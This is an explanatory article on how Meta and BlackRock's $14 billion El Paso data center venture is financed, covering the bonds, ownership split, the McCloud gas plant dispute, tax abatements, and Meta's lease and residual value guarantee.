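# How the Meta–BlackRock El Paso data center is financed

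## What did Meta and BlackRock agree, and what does the $14 billion pay for?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building a data center campus in Northeast El Paso, Texas. Data centers are buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running, and the industry measures their size by how much electricity they can draw. Meta plans a capacity of 1 gigawatt for the campus, which will serve its AI models and existing apps. The finished campus could use the output of more than four plants like the 228-megawatt gas-fired one that the local utility opened in 2023.

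On 28 July 2026 Meta and BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, announced a venture to own the campus. Under the terms Meta (2026) published, funds managed by BlackRock take 80% of the venture and Meta keeps 20%, and they share about $14 billion of development costs in the same proportion. Meta contributes the land and the unfinished buildings, and BlackRock contributes cash, much of it from a $12.5 billion debt financing. Meta rents the whole campus for four years at first, and for up to 20 if it uses all its options to extend. It also guarantees part of the campus's value for most of that time, and manages the construction and, later, the property.

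### Some terms

Meta is a hyperscaler, a company that runs computing at the largest scale, like Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets like buildings and servers. If Meta had built the El Paso campus alone, the whole cost would have been Meta's capex.

The deal instead runs through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). An SPV is a company set up for a single deal to keep its debts separate from its sponsor's. If the deal goes badly, lenders can claim what the SPV owns and whatever its contracts entitle it to, but they generally have no claim on the sponsor's other business. The venture is one SPV. Another, a BlackRock-linked holding company called Sopaipilla Investor, owns 80% of the venture and issued the bonds. Meta is not the borrower, but its rent and guarantee still matter a great deal to Sopaipilla Investor, which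 is.

In a leaseback, a company transfers property to another owner and then rents it back. *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture to build an El Paso* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Meta as leasing the campus back, which is fair as shorthand but only partly accurate. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion, roughly a sixth of the planned cost. Most of what Meta will rent did not exist when the companies announced the deal, and Meta will never have owned that part outright.

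A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays above US Treasury bonds of similar maturity. If a Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a company's bond yields 6%, the spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Investors ask for a wider spread when they see more risk, or when a bond is unfamiliar or hard to sell. Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk of default. Grades of BBB- and higher count as investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. The cutoff matters because many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk they may hold.

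### How the project grew

The project started at a small fraction of its present size. In December 2023, El Paso signed an incentive agreement with Wurldwide LLC, a Meta affiliate, for a data center on a 1,000-acre property. The Texas Tribune reported that the tax breaks depended on an investment of $800 million. By the groundbreaking in October 2025, Meta had raised its planned spending to $1.5 billion.

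The expected demand for electricity also grew. Wurldwide first asked El Paso Electric, the local utility, for 220 megawatts. According to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026), the utility later projected demand of more than 440 megawatts by 2027 and possibly a gigawatt by 2029.

On 26 March 2026 Meta raised its commitment again, to more than $10 billion, and said the site would come online in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). By early May, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were leading work on an outside financing package of roughly $13 billion, people familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026). They expected a large majority of it to be debt and the rest equity. Meta already had a model for such a deal in the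 venture it formed for its Hyperion campus in October 2025, in which funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% (Meta, 2025).

The El Paso announcement followed on 28 July. Meta said it had chosen BlackRock after a "highly competitive process" and expected the transaction to close in the coming days.

### Which billions are which

The many dollar figures in news about the El Paso data center are confusing because some are successive versions of the same budget and others are unrelated.

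| Amount | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | December 2023 | Investment required for the city's tax abatement |
| $1.5 billion | October 2025 | Meta's planned spending at the groundbreaking |
| Over $10 billion | March 2026 | Meta's planned spending on a 1-gigawatt campus |
| Roughly $13 billion | May 2026 | Financing package under negotiation, debt and equity together |
| About $14 billion | July 2026 | Development costs that the two owners share |
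| $12.5 billion | July 2026 | Debt that helps to fund BlackRock's side |
| About $13 billion | July 2026 | Starting threshold of Meta's guarantee |

The Texas Tribune described the October 2025 project as a 1-gigawatt data center for $1.5 billion. That can't have been the price of a full gigawatt if the campus now costs $14 billion without its servers, so it was probably the budget for an early part of a site with room to expand. *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant to power Meta* (Perez, 2026) reports that the first phase of the campus needs 220 megawatts and that a second phase, which Meta decided to bring forward, accounts for the rest of the early demand.

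Meta did not define the "more than $10 billion" it announced in March. The figure is compatible with $14 billion, and the simplest reading is that Meta gave a cautious round number in the spring and a more exact one in the summer. But Meta repeated the older figure in July, calling the data center "an investment of over $10 billion from Meta" in the same announcement that gave the $14 billion. Meta's 20% share of $14 billion is only $2.8 billion, so either Meta was still quoting the cost of the whole campus as its own investment, or the $10 billion includes things outside the venture, such as servers. These two readings differ by many billions of dollars.

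The $13 billion reported in May also doesn't match any figure in the final deal. Bloomberg's sources were describing debt and equity together, while in July the debt alone came to $12.5 billion (rounded from $12.55 billion of bonds). The deal may have grown between May and July, or the early figure may have been imprecise. The $13 billion in Meta's guarantee is a separate figure. It is the value against which the two sides would measure a shortfall, and nobody raised or spent that amount.

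The bonds raise $12.5 billion, about $1.3 billion more than BlackRock's funds owe for construction. Their 80% share of the $14 billion development costs is about $11.2 billion, and Meta pays for its own share separately, so the owners' contribution is not simply the $1.5 billion of costs left after subtracting the debt. Meta also said that the debt would fund only a portion of BlackRock's investment, which means the total investment exceeds BlackRock's share of construction by even more than $1.3 billion. Interest and fees probably explain much of the difference, since a borrower with no rental income until a building opens normally has to raise money for them too. The July announcement contains no breakdown.

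### What the $14 billion leaves out

Meta defined the $14 billion as the cost of "the buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure at the campus". That should mean the buildings, the equipment that distributes electricity around the site, the equipment that cools the computers, and the network connections. Meta has not published how much each part costs.

The $14 billion does not cover the servers or their AI chips. This is by far the largest omission, since the computing equipment in an AI data center ordinarily costs more than the buildings. The $14 billion pays for a gigawatt of space to run computers in, so a gigawatt of working AI capacity will cost more. Meta gave no price for El Paso's servers when it announced the venture and has yet to disclose one.

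Drawing the line there makes financial sense because a building with a heavy electrical supply can be used for decades, in principle by a different tenant, while AI chips lose their value within years. Outside investors who own the shell are exposed to future demand for data center space in El Paso, but whoever buys the servers bears the risk of not knowing what a 2028 chip will sell for in 2032.

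### The gas plant next door

The $14 billion also doesn't cover the power plant that the campus needs. El Paso is outside ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, although some reports of the deal place it inside. The city gets its electricity from El Paso Electric, which runs its own system under state regulation and could not expand it as fast as Meta wanted.

El Paso Electric therefore applied to build a gas-fired plant called McCloud on 31 acres beside the campus. Perez reported that McCloud would consist of 813 modular generators of 450 kilowatts each, for a total of 366 megawatts, and that Enchanted Rock, a Houston company, would build and operate them. Small generators were the fastest way to get power by 2027. The utility told regulators that solar would have needed thousands of acres next to the site, which were not available, and that large gas turbines would take up to three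 years to obtain.

Building McCloud quickly adds to its cost. The utility's original application estimated $473 million. City of El Paso's *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN, Cites Deficient Analysis* (2026) gives a figure of $551.8 million by June 2026, or about $1,500 per kilowatt. Newman 6, the 228-megawatt gas plant that El Paso Electric opened in 2023, cost $217 million, or about $950 per kilowatt. Prices have risen since then, so the comparison is rough, but the city also argued that the turbines in the utility's own resource plan would be cheaper than McCloud, burn less fuel per unit of power and last longer. It also objected that El Paso Electric had sought no competitive bids and had picked the project at Wurldwide's direction.

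The choice of gas also upset people in El Paso because the utility's chief executive, Kelly Tomblin, had told the *El Paso Times* in 2024 that Meta required solar or other renewable power for the site. The city's contract only required Wurldwide to explore alternative energy, which it "shall not be obligated to pursue." Meta has since said it will pay for renewable generation elsewhere to match all the electricity the campus uses.

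Deciding who would pay for the McCloud plant took most of 2026. El Paso Electric planned to finance construction with its own cash, equity and debt, then recover the money from Meta through a special rate. During a five-year "bridge period", the plant would serve only the data center, with no connection to the wider grid, and Meta would pay all the costs. Afterwards, the utility would ask to connect McCloud to its system and include the plant's cost in general rates. Argus Media noted that the application did not specify who would then pay the cost that remained. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus that there was little precedent for a temporary arrangement of this kind.

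El Paso's residents could have had to pay for the later years of McCloud, a plant that the utility built for one customer. The city joined the case in January and asked the regulators in June to reject the application. Ramirez (2026), in *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers from Meta data center*, reported that two administrative law judges largely sided with the city on 23 September. They recommended approval only if other customers were protected from paying McCloud's construction and operating costs for the whole life of the plant. El Paso Electric could still argue later for shifting costs to those customers, but it would have to persuade the regulators first. The city wanted a broader promise, a "full hold harmless", that would also cover indirect losses, such as losing the credit that customers receive when the utility sells spare power to others.

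The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the plant on 3 December 2026 and required Meta to pay all costs associated with it, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*. McCloud should start up in 2027 without a grid connection and could connect later. The commissioners also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue, which suggests they did not think a ruling on one plant would settle the wider problem.

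Meta must also pay about half a billion dollars, plus fuel and operating costs, that the venture's budget does not include. It pays this over time for an asset that another company finances and owns, much as it will for the buildings. McCloud covers only a little over a third of a gigawatt. The rest has to come through El Paso Electric's wider system, which needs new generation and transmission before it can carry the full load. The utility has proposed a 345-kilovolt line to a point called McCloud Central. *Community meeting discusses proposed El Paso Electric transmission line project* (Zepeda, 2026) covered a public meeting about the line in November. Given the shared name, the line may help to serve the campus, but that is only an inference.

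### The tax abatements

Local tax incentives also lower the project's cost. Under the 2023 agreement, the city forgoes up to 80% of its property taxes on the data center for 15 years once Wurldwide has invested $800 million. El Paso County also offered an abatement. The *El Paso Times* reported that these incentives could be worth up to $110 million, a figure that The Texas Tribune repeated in early 2026.

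That is less than 1% of $14 billion, but the estimate may be out of date. An abatement is a percentage of a tax bill, which depends on the property's value. If the agreements contain no cap, a campus worth many times the original $800 million would save Meta much more. The public also gains more from a bigger campus. In April 2026 the City of El Paso projected more than $400 million in tax revenue for itself over 25 years, and more than $1 billion for the other local taxing bodies combined.

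In return, the agreements with the city require a modest 50 full-time positions. Meta now says there will be 300 once the campus is complete, and more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak.

The incentives became unpopular as the project grew, but the city cannot easily withdraw them. Its staff advised the council in April that ending the agreements without cause could expose El Paso to a liability of more than $1 billion. The city could terminate for cause if Wurldwide failed to meet its obligations, but only after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. *Meta says it will keep supporting projects in El Paso* (Gallegos, 2026) reports that in June, seven weeks before the BlackRock announcement, the council voted down a proposal for negotiations that might have cancelled the tax agreement. When investors bought into the campus, the city therefore had doubts about the project but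 had decided, on legal advice, to honor its contracts.

### Where construction stands

At the end of 2026, the campus is still more than a year from its planned opening. Meta counted over 2,300 workers on the site in late July, a little over half the peak it expects. The land and unfinished work it was about to hand over made up about a sixth of the development budget, so most of the spending was still to come.

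The venture expects to begin bringing capacity online in 2028, which leaves open when the full gigawatt will be ready. El Paso Electric projects more than 440 megawatts of demand a year earlier, in 2027, and possibly the full gigawatt in 2029. The 2027 demand may just be the power needed to test equipment before the first buildings open, or the utility may have planned around an earlier schedule.

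## Who puts in the money, and how does it come to 80/20?

The money for the El Paso campus comes from bond investors, from clients of BlackRock's private funds, and from Meta. The bond investors supply by far the most and own none of the campus. They lend $12.55 billion to Sopaipilla Investor, which holds 80% of the venture, and the venture owns the campus and rents it to Meta. Quartz gives the venture's formal name as Project Sopaipilla Holdings. (A sopaipilla is a fried pastry popular in the Southwest. The borrower in the Hyperion deal, in Louisiana, is Beignet Investor.)

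Rent flows the other way, from Meta to the venture. The venture keeps what it needs for expenses and distributes the rest to its two owners. Sopaipilla Investor uses its share to pay the bondholders, and BlackRock's funds get whatever is left. If the venture distributes cash in proportion to ownership, as joint ventures usually do, a fifth goes back to Meta and only four-fifths can go toward the bonds. At the 7.534% yield reported in Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026), interest comes to about $945 million a year. The venture would then have to distribute almost $1.2 billion a year to cover the interest alone.

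Borrowing one level above the venture puts the $12.55 billion of debt on BlackRock's side only. If the venture had borrowed the money itself, which would have been simpler, Meta would own a fifth of a company with that debt, and the lenders would come ahead of Meta as well as BlackRock. The current arrangement gives bondholders a less direct claim on the buildings. S&P Global, a rating agency, rated the bonds one notch below Meta itself because of "the absence of a direct asset pledge", meaning the lenders have no mortgage on the campus, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026).

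### Who is BlackRock here?

Two BlackRock units manage the 80% stake. Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) invests in infrastructure such as airports, pipelines and power plants. HPS Investment Partners specializes in private credit, meaning loans that funds make directly to companies. Both were independent until BlackRock bought GIP in 2024 and HPS in 2025. *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026) names the first of these owners as Global Infrastructure Management, GIP's management company. The July announcement does not give each unit's share of the stake.

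The money in funds managed by BlackRock belongs mostly to clients, typically pension funds, insurers and other large institutions. BlackRock collects fees for investing it. If the campus does badly, the clients bear most of the loss, and BlackRock's own shareholders lose mainly future fees.

Meta manages both the construction and the property, even though BlackRock holds an 80% stake. BTW Media cautioned before the bond sale that the 80/20 split describes economic ownership, and that other contracts normally settle who controls construction and operations.

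### The payments at closing

Meta had already bought the land and begun to build before BlackRock's funds put in any money. The payments at financial close, when the contracts take effect and the first money moves, bring the two sides' contributions to 80/20. The figures below are rounded and in billions of dollars.

| | BlackRock funds | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at closing | 4.9 in cash | 2.3 in land and unfinished construction | 7.2 |
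| Distribution | None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Net contribution | 4.9 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Share of $14 billion development costs | 11.2 | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Still to contribute | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.8 |

Without the distribution, Meta would have supplied 32% of the $7.2 billion. BlackRock could have brought that share down to 20% by paying in more, but it would have had to put in $9.2 billion, four times Meta's $2.3 billion, on the first day, well before the builders needed it. It was easier to give Meta some of its money back. That leaves the venture with the land, the unfinished buildings and about $3.9 billion in cash, presumably for the next stage of construction.

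The net contributions are 79% and 21%, and rounding in the published figures can explain the difference from 80/20. For example, if BlackRock paid $4.88 billion, Meta's assets were worth $2.26 billion and the distribution was $1.04 billion, the split would be exactly 80/20, and each figure would round to the published one.

The $1 billion returns part of what Meta had put into the site. Meta made a profit only if the $2.3 billion valuation is more than it had spent, and the announcement does not include that cost.

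The last row of the table depends on counting the closing contributions toward the $14 billion, which is the natural reading of "total development costs". If so, Meta still owes the venture $1.5 billion. But it received $1 billion at closing, so it needs only about $500 million more to fund its share of the buildings over the rest of construction, not including its servers and rent.

### Don't add the $4.9 billion to the bonds

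News reports often list BlackRock's $4.9 billion beside the $12.5 billion of debt, but the two probably shouldn't be added together. Stanciuc describes the debt as the "balance" of the project's cost after the contributions from BlackRock and Meta. If so, the debt and the contributions would total $18.7 billion after subtracting Meta's distribution, which is more than the campus's $14 billion budget.

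The sum is too high because it counts some dollars twice. BlackRock's funds contribute to the venture through Sopaipilla Investor, which gets most of its cash from the bonds. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale, describes the proceeds as funding "a portion of BlackRock's investment", as Meta does. Milbank's figure of $12.6 billion is for the same offering, rounded up. The $4.9 billion is the first installment of BlackRock's $11.2 billion share, most of which comes from the $12.55 billion in bonds.

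### Why borrow more than the whole share?

The bonds still raise about $1.35 billion more than BlackRock's side owes for development, and the funds also put in some of their own money. The DESK reports that Sopaipilla Investor expected to raise another $1.3 billion in equity, which is money from the owners that doesn't have to be repaid, and to earn $300 million in interest. It gives no source for these figures, but they immediately follow a quotation from S&P, whose rating reports often contain such forecasts.

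With those figures, it's possible to draw up a rough account for Sopaipilla Investor:

| Sopaipilla Investor | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bonds | 12.55 |
| Equity from BlackRock's funds | 1.3 |
| Interest earned on unspent cash | 0.3 |
| Total sources | 14.15 |
| Share of development costs | −11.2 |
| Left for everything else | 2.95 |

The companies have not itemized that $2.95 billion, but most of it is probably for interest until the rent begins. Interest paid out of the loan itself is called capitalized interest. At $945 million a year, $2.95 billion would cover a little over three years of interest, or until the autumn of 2029. Rent should begin before then if the first buildings open on schedule, which would leave some money for a reserve against delays and for bank and legal fees. BTW Media lists the same kinds of costs, along with contingencies, as general reasons why a financing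 can exceed a building's price.

The $300 million of interest income also looks plausible. If the $4.9 billion for closing came entirely from the bonds, $7.65 billion would remain. If Sopaipilla Investor spent that evenly over two years and earned 4% on the unspent part, it would earn about $306 million. It would also be paying 7.5% on the same money, so borrowing everything at the start would lose money on the unspent part. In exchange, the builders do not have to worry about whether investors will still buy data center debt in 2027.

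### How much of the money is really the funds' own?

The best available figure for what BlackRock's funds put in without borrowing is $1.3 billion of equity, though this may be slightly too high. The banks first marketed $12.3 billion of bonds, then increased the offering by about $273 million, according to Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026). If The DESK's figure dates from the smaller offering, and the extra borrowing replaced equity, the funds needed to put in only about $1 billion. But the extra borrowing could equally have gone into reserves.

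Either way, equity makes up only 8% to 9% of the money Sopaipilla Investor raised from its owners and lenders. Even if the funds put in all $1.3 billion at closing, the other $3.6 billion of the $4.9 billion "cash contribution" was borrowed.

Meta's $2.8 billion, by contrast, comes from Meta itself, with no borrowing by a holding company in between. Meta therefore puts in more than twice as much of its own money as the owners of the other 80%, though it owns only 20%. Each side's ownership depends on how much it pays into the venture, whether that money came from a pension fund or a bondholder.

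### What does BlackRock gain, and what could it lose?

Putting in so little equity magnifies gains and losses. Here is an example with assumed numbers in roughly El Paso's proportions. An investor buys a $100 million stake in a building with $10 million of its own money and $90 million borrowed at 7.5%, so interest is $6.75 million a year. If the stake earns 8.5%, the investor keeps $1.75 million, a return of 17.5% on its $10 million. If the stake earns 7%, the return falls to 2.5%. At 6.5%, the income no longer covers the interest. Selling the stake for $110 million would double the investor's $10 million, and selling it for $90 million would lose all of it.

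El Paso is safer than this example in one respect, because Meta's lease commits it to pay rent and Meta guarantees part of the campus's value. But the guarantee protects the bondholders more than BlackRock's funds, because the bondholders have first claim on any money that reaches Sopaipilla Investor. A payment from Meta could repay the bondholders in full and still leave the funds with nothing.

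BlackRock's funds do best if Meta stays for 20 years. The bonds fall due in 2048, about when the lease would end if Meta used every extension. By then the rent would have paid off the debt, and the funds would own 80% of a debt-free campus with a gigawatt of power. Nobody knows what a 20-year-old data center will be worth then, but the electrical connection alone might be valuable.

An early departure would be much worse for BlackRock's funds. Meta can first leave after four years. If the bonds are repaid like a 20-year mortgage, with equal payments from 2028, about 90% of the principal would still be outstanding in 2032. The funds would then need a new tenant or a buyer, quite possibly during the same glut of computing capacity that had led Meta to leave. On Meta's second-quarter earnings call, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, presented the ability to reconsider its needs every four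 years as an advantage of such partnerships.

Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) calls the general problem a "maturity mismatch". The Next Web's *BlackRock is raising $12bn to build Meta a data centre* (2026) makes a similar argument but adds that the chips in the building lose their value within a few years. The venture won't own the chips, so the funds should worry about a change in how much space Meta wants or what kind of building the chips of the 2030s require.

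For BlackRock as a company, the attraction is higher fees. It manages about $15 trillion, much of it in index funds that charge clients a few hundredths of a percent a year. Private infrastructure and credit funds charge many times more, and often take a share of the profits too. According to The Next Web, BlackRock spent about $25 billion buying GIP and HPS to expand this business, and its chief executive, Larry Fink, told analysts in July that the two were "coming together on the origination side". Origination means finding and arranging new investments rather than buying ones that others have arranged.

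El Paso was an opportunity for BlackRock to show that this works. Until then, rivals including Blue Owl and Blackstone had led the largest data center financings. In the announcement, Fink said companies wanted long-term partners for their most important projects and that BlackRock was "built to meet that need." He also mentioned the investment opportunities BlackRock could offer clients. The strategy makes sense, even allowing for a chief executive's tendency to promote a new deal. A company like Meta needs billions of dollars at once, and BlackRock has clients looking to invest that much. If BlackRock arranges the deal itself, it can earn fees for decades.

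JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley advised Meta on the venture and also sold the bonds for Sopaipilla Investor. Meta brought the basic design from Hyperion.

### BlackRock's other business with Meta

BlackRock was already a lender to Hyperion. It bought more than $3 billion of the $27 billion in bonds that Beignet Investor sold in October 2025, according to Quartz, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. That is more than twice the equity that BlackRock's funds appear to have put into El Paso.

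At Hyperion, BlackRock's clients are creditors. They get paid before Blue Owl's funds do, but can expect at most their interest and their money back. BlackRock's funds are owners at El Paso, so they get paid after the creditors and have more to gain if the campus does well.

The lenders in the El Paso deal are the investors who bought the bonds, and BlackRock's holding company owes them the money. Several reports are imprecise about this and put BlackRock on both sides of the deal. The Next Web, for example, says BlackRock owns the buildings, lends the money and collects the rent. Other BlackRock funds may have bought some of the bonds, as they did at Hyperion, but the July announcement does not name the buyers.

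By borrowing for one group of clients in the El Paso deal, BlackRock may have slightly reduced the value of the Beignet notes another group already owned. When the El Paso bonds launched, they yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than a Beignet note due in 2049, Advisor Perspectives reported. A large new supply of similar bonds at a higher yield makes the older ones less attractive, which tends to lower their price. Any such effect is hard to separate from everything else that was happening to technology bonds in July.

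BlackRock is also connected to Meta through Aligned Data Centers, a developer that builds data centers and rents them out. In October 2025, BlackRock's GIP agreed to buy Aligned together with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investor group BlackRock helped found. Quartz and The Next Web both say that BlackRock bought Aligned for $40 billion, but that figure includes Aligned's debt, and only part of it is BlackRock clients' money.

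In July 2026, around the time of the El Paso bond sale, news came out that Meta had agreed to lease a large project that Aligned is developing in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. This is a more ordinary arrangement, in which a developer builds a data center and a technology company rents it.

BlackRock's clients now depend on Meta as a tenant in Texas and Pennsylvania and as the company behind their bonds in Louisiana. Through its index funds, BlackRock is also one of Meta's largest shareholders. The Next Web raises the concern that this concentrates much of the AI buildout in one firm. The losses would be less concentrated, because a pension fund that invests with GIP does not automatically own Beignet bonds. But if Meta decided it needed far fewer data centers, all of these investments would probably lose value together, and a client who spread its money across several BlackRock funds might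 be less diversified than it thought.

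## What has Meta promised as tenant and guarantor?

Nearly all the money that BlackRock's funds and the bondholders expect from El Paso has to come from Meta, under two kinds of contract. The leases require Meta to pay rent, and the residual value guarantees (RVGs) require it to pay if, under certain conditions, the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. The leases commit Meta to paying rent for such a short time that investors would probably not have lent $12.55 billion without the guarantees.

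### A 20-year lease in four-year pieces

Meta leases the whole campus for four years and has four options to extend, for a possible total of 20 years. If the extensions are equally long, Meta could leave at the end of year 4, 8, 12 or 16. It has no duty to extend, so only the first four years of rent are certain.

A four-year initial term is short for a data center of this size, as Bisnow observed of the same term at Hyperion. A 15-year initial term is common, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that are up to the tenant, so the debt normally can't run longer than the initial term.

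The July announcement gives no start date for the rent, only an expected date of 2028 for the first capacity to come online. The bonds mature in November 2048, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond*. At Hyperion, the leases start on 1 June 2029, according to *Study* by the investment blogger findvalue23, and the Beignet notes mature 20 years later, in 2049. If El Paso's bonds also mature 20 years after the leases start, rent begins in late 2028 and Meta can first leave in late 2032. However, there are several leases, and different buildings may start on different dates.

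### What a triple-net lease adds

Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The landlord's income barely changes from year to year, so the rent resembles the interest on a bond. Clifford Chance explains that if the landlord pays those costs instead, rating agencies want a maintenance reserve and more income for each dollar of debt, so the landlord can't borrow as much.

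Meta did not say in July whether the El Paso leases are triple-net, but they very likely are. Oracle's campus in Michigan is similar in size, with 974 megawatts and $14 billion of notes, and the rating agency KBRA (2026) describes all four of the campus's leases as triple-net.

Taxes would be a small part of the bill. The city projects more than $1.4 billion in local tax revenue over 25 years, or about $56 million a year, and some of that may not be property tax. Maintenance could cost more as the campus ages, because Meta would have to repair a cooling system that wore out in year 12, for example. Meta also needs electricity, which is a separate expense under any lease.

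### How much is the rent?

The announcement doesn't state the rent, but the debt allows a rough estimate. Repaying $12.55 billion over 20 years at 7.534% in equal annual payments takes about $1.23 billion a year. If Sopaipilla Investor receives four-fifths of the venture's distributions, the venture has to distribute about $1.54 billion a year to cover those payments. Any profit for BlackRock's funds would require larger distributions.

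El Paso's rent can be checked against the rent at Hyperion, another Meta campus. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put its Hyperion rent commitment at $12.31 billion for the initial four years. That is about 11.4% of the campus's $27 billion development cost per year. At the same rate, rent on the $14 billion El Paso campus would be about $1.6 billion a year.

The two methods give similar results, so $1.6 billion a year is a reasonable guess for the rent, or $6.4 billion over the first four years. That estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars a year. El Paso's debt costs more than Hyperion's did, which would push the rent up. The rent could be lower if the contracts give Sopaipilla Investor more than four-fifths of the cash. Meta should also get some of the rent back through its 20% stake in the venture, about $300 million a year if the venture distributes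 nearly all its income in proportion to ownership.

The rent probably follows a fixed schedule for all 20 years. Clifford Chance recommends a set annual increase that continues through any extensions, because a reset to market rates would make the income too uncertain to borrow against. If the El Paso lease follows that advice, Meta already knows what it would pay in 2040. It can stay if that rent turns out to be cheap and leave otherwise, subject to the guarantee.

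### Meta also runs the building site

Meta will manage the campus's construction, administration and property, and will be the only occupant when the campus is complete. A landlord would usually manage these things itself or hire another company to do so. Meta has more experience with data centers than almost any company BlackRock could hire, and it is building for its own equipment.

BlackRock's funds risk having to cover cost overruns because they own 80% of a project whose budget the tenant controls. The two sides have committed to pay their shares of about $14 billion, but the announcement does not cover what happens if the campus costs more. If it cost $16 billion, BlackRock's side would owe $1.6 billion of the extra $2 billion on a plain 80/20 split. That is more than all the equity its funds appear to have put in, and bond investors would not want to depend on the funds finding that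 money.

Meta has probably accepted much of the risk of delays and cost overruns. In explaining its rating, S&P cited a "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta during the construction and operations phases", as quoted by The DESK. Clifford Chance notes that bonds tend to be rated junk when bondholders keep the construction risk, and El Paso's bonds are rated well above that.

The transfer could be a promise by Meta to finish the campus, to pay any costs above the budget, or to start paying rent on a fixed date whether or not the buildings are ready. The Hyperion leases use a fixed date, according to findvalue23. If construction runs late, Meta still pays the full rent and gets credits that it recovers gradually. The same term would explain S&P's wording about El Paso, but S&P does not identify the mechanism.

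### How the guarantee works

Meta's guarantee protects a threshold value, which starts at about $13 billion across the campus and falls over time. The starting figure is slightly more than the $12.55 billion of bonds. It makes sense for the threshold to fall with the debt, since the venture needs less protection as the rent pays off the bonds. The announcement does not include the schedule for lowering the threshold.

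A drop in the campus's value does not by itself require Meta to pay under the guarantee. The July terms also require "certain conditions" to be met within the first 16 years of the lease, but don't define them. Meta's filing on Hyperion gives one condition, that Meta terminates a lease or declines to renew it, and mentions others without listing them. If El Paso's guarantee works the same way, Meta would owe only the rent while it is a tenant, even if the campus lost half its value.

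Once the conditions are met, someone has to determine the property's fair value, roughly what a willing buyer would pay. Meta then owes at most the threshold minus that value. It owes nothing if the property is worth more than the threshold.

The three cases below assume that Meta leaves the whole campus at the end of year four, when the threshold has fallen to $11 billion, and that all the conditions are met. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

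| Fair value of the campus | Meta's maximum payment | Value plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |

In the two bad cases, the venture ends up with property and cash worth $11 billion in total, however far the property's value has fallen. In the good case, it keeps the extra $1 billion, and Meta benefits only through its 20% stake.

The threshold applies to each covered property separately, which could make the guarantee more expensive for Meta than the campus-wide totals imply. Suppose two buildings each have a threshold of $5.5 billion, and one is worth $7 billion and the other $4 billion. Their total value of $11 billion equals their combined threshold, so a single guarantee on the whole campus would cost Meta nothing. Separate guarantees would cost it $1.5 billion for the weaker building, unless the contracts let it count the surplus on the other. But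 separate leases should allow Meta to give up one building and keep the rest.

### Who decides what the campus is worth?

The July announcement doesn't say who determines fair value. Contracts like this commonly rely on an independent appraiser or on the price in a sale. The choice matters because each $1 billion reduction in the valuation can add $1 billion to Meta's payment.

Much about the campus's fair value would be open to dispute. A gigawatt campus with a reliable tenant is worth far more than an empty one, and fair value comes up because the tenant is leaving. Few comparable sales exist, and an appraiser would have to guess how long the buildings would stand empty, what the next tenant would pay and how much it would cost to adapt the campus.

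Meta may also have little control over the search for that tenant. At Hyperion, it cannot direct remarketing, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings. If El Paso has the same arrangement, BlackRock's side would look for a buyer or tenant while Meta covered part of any shortfall. BlackRock's funds would want a high price if the campus might bring them more than the threshold. But if it was clearly worth less, a better price would mainly reduce Meta's payment, and the funds would have little reason to hold out for one. A well-drafted contract would address this, for example by requiring an independent valuation or a minimum marketing period.

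It also isn't clear how the money would be divided. In the $9 billion case, the venture would have $11 billion after selling the campus and receiving Meta's payment. An 80/20 split would give Sopaipilla Investor $8.8 billion, but if it repays its bonds in equal installments, it would still owe about $11.3 billion at that point. S&P is unlikely to have rated the bonds one notch below Meta with a gap that large, so either the real threshold stays higher for longer or the contracts give Sopaipilla Investor more than 80% of the proceeds.

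### The choice at the end of year four

Meta's first decision will likely come around the time its first servers wear out. Capacity puts the useful life of AI chips at three to five years. If Meta installs servers in 2028, it will decide in 2032 whether to fill the same buildings with a new generation of servers, which would probably cost more than the rent.

If Meta still needs the campus, it will almost certainly renew its lease, because moving a gigawatt of computing would require another site with that much power, and building one takes years.

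The decision is harder if Meta no longer needs all the space. Take the $5 billion case, and assume that four more years cost $6.4 billion in rent and that the threshold falls from $11 billion to $9 billion by the end of year eight. Leaving at once costs Meta $6 billion. What renewing costs depends on where the value of the campus goes next:

| Value of the campus at the end of year eight | Rent for years 5–8 | Guarantee payment on leaving then | Total | Extra cost compared with leaving in year four |
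|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $6.4 billion | $5 billion | $11.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $9 billion or more | $6.4 billion | 0 | $6.4 billion | $0.4 billion |

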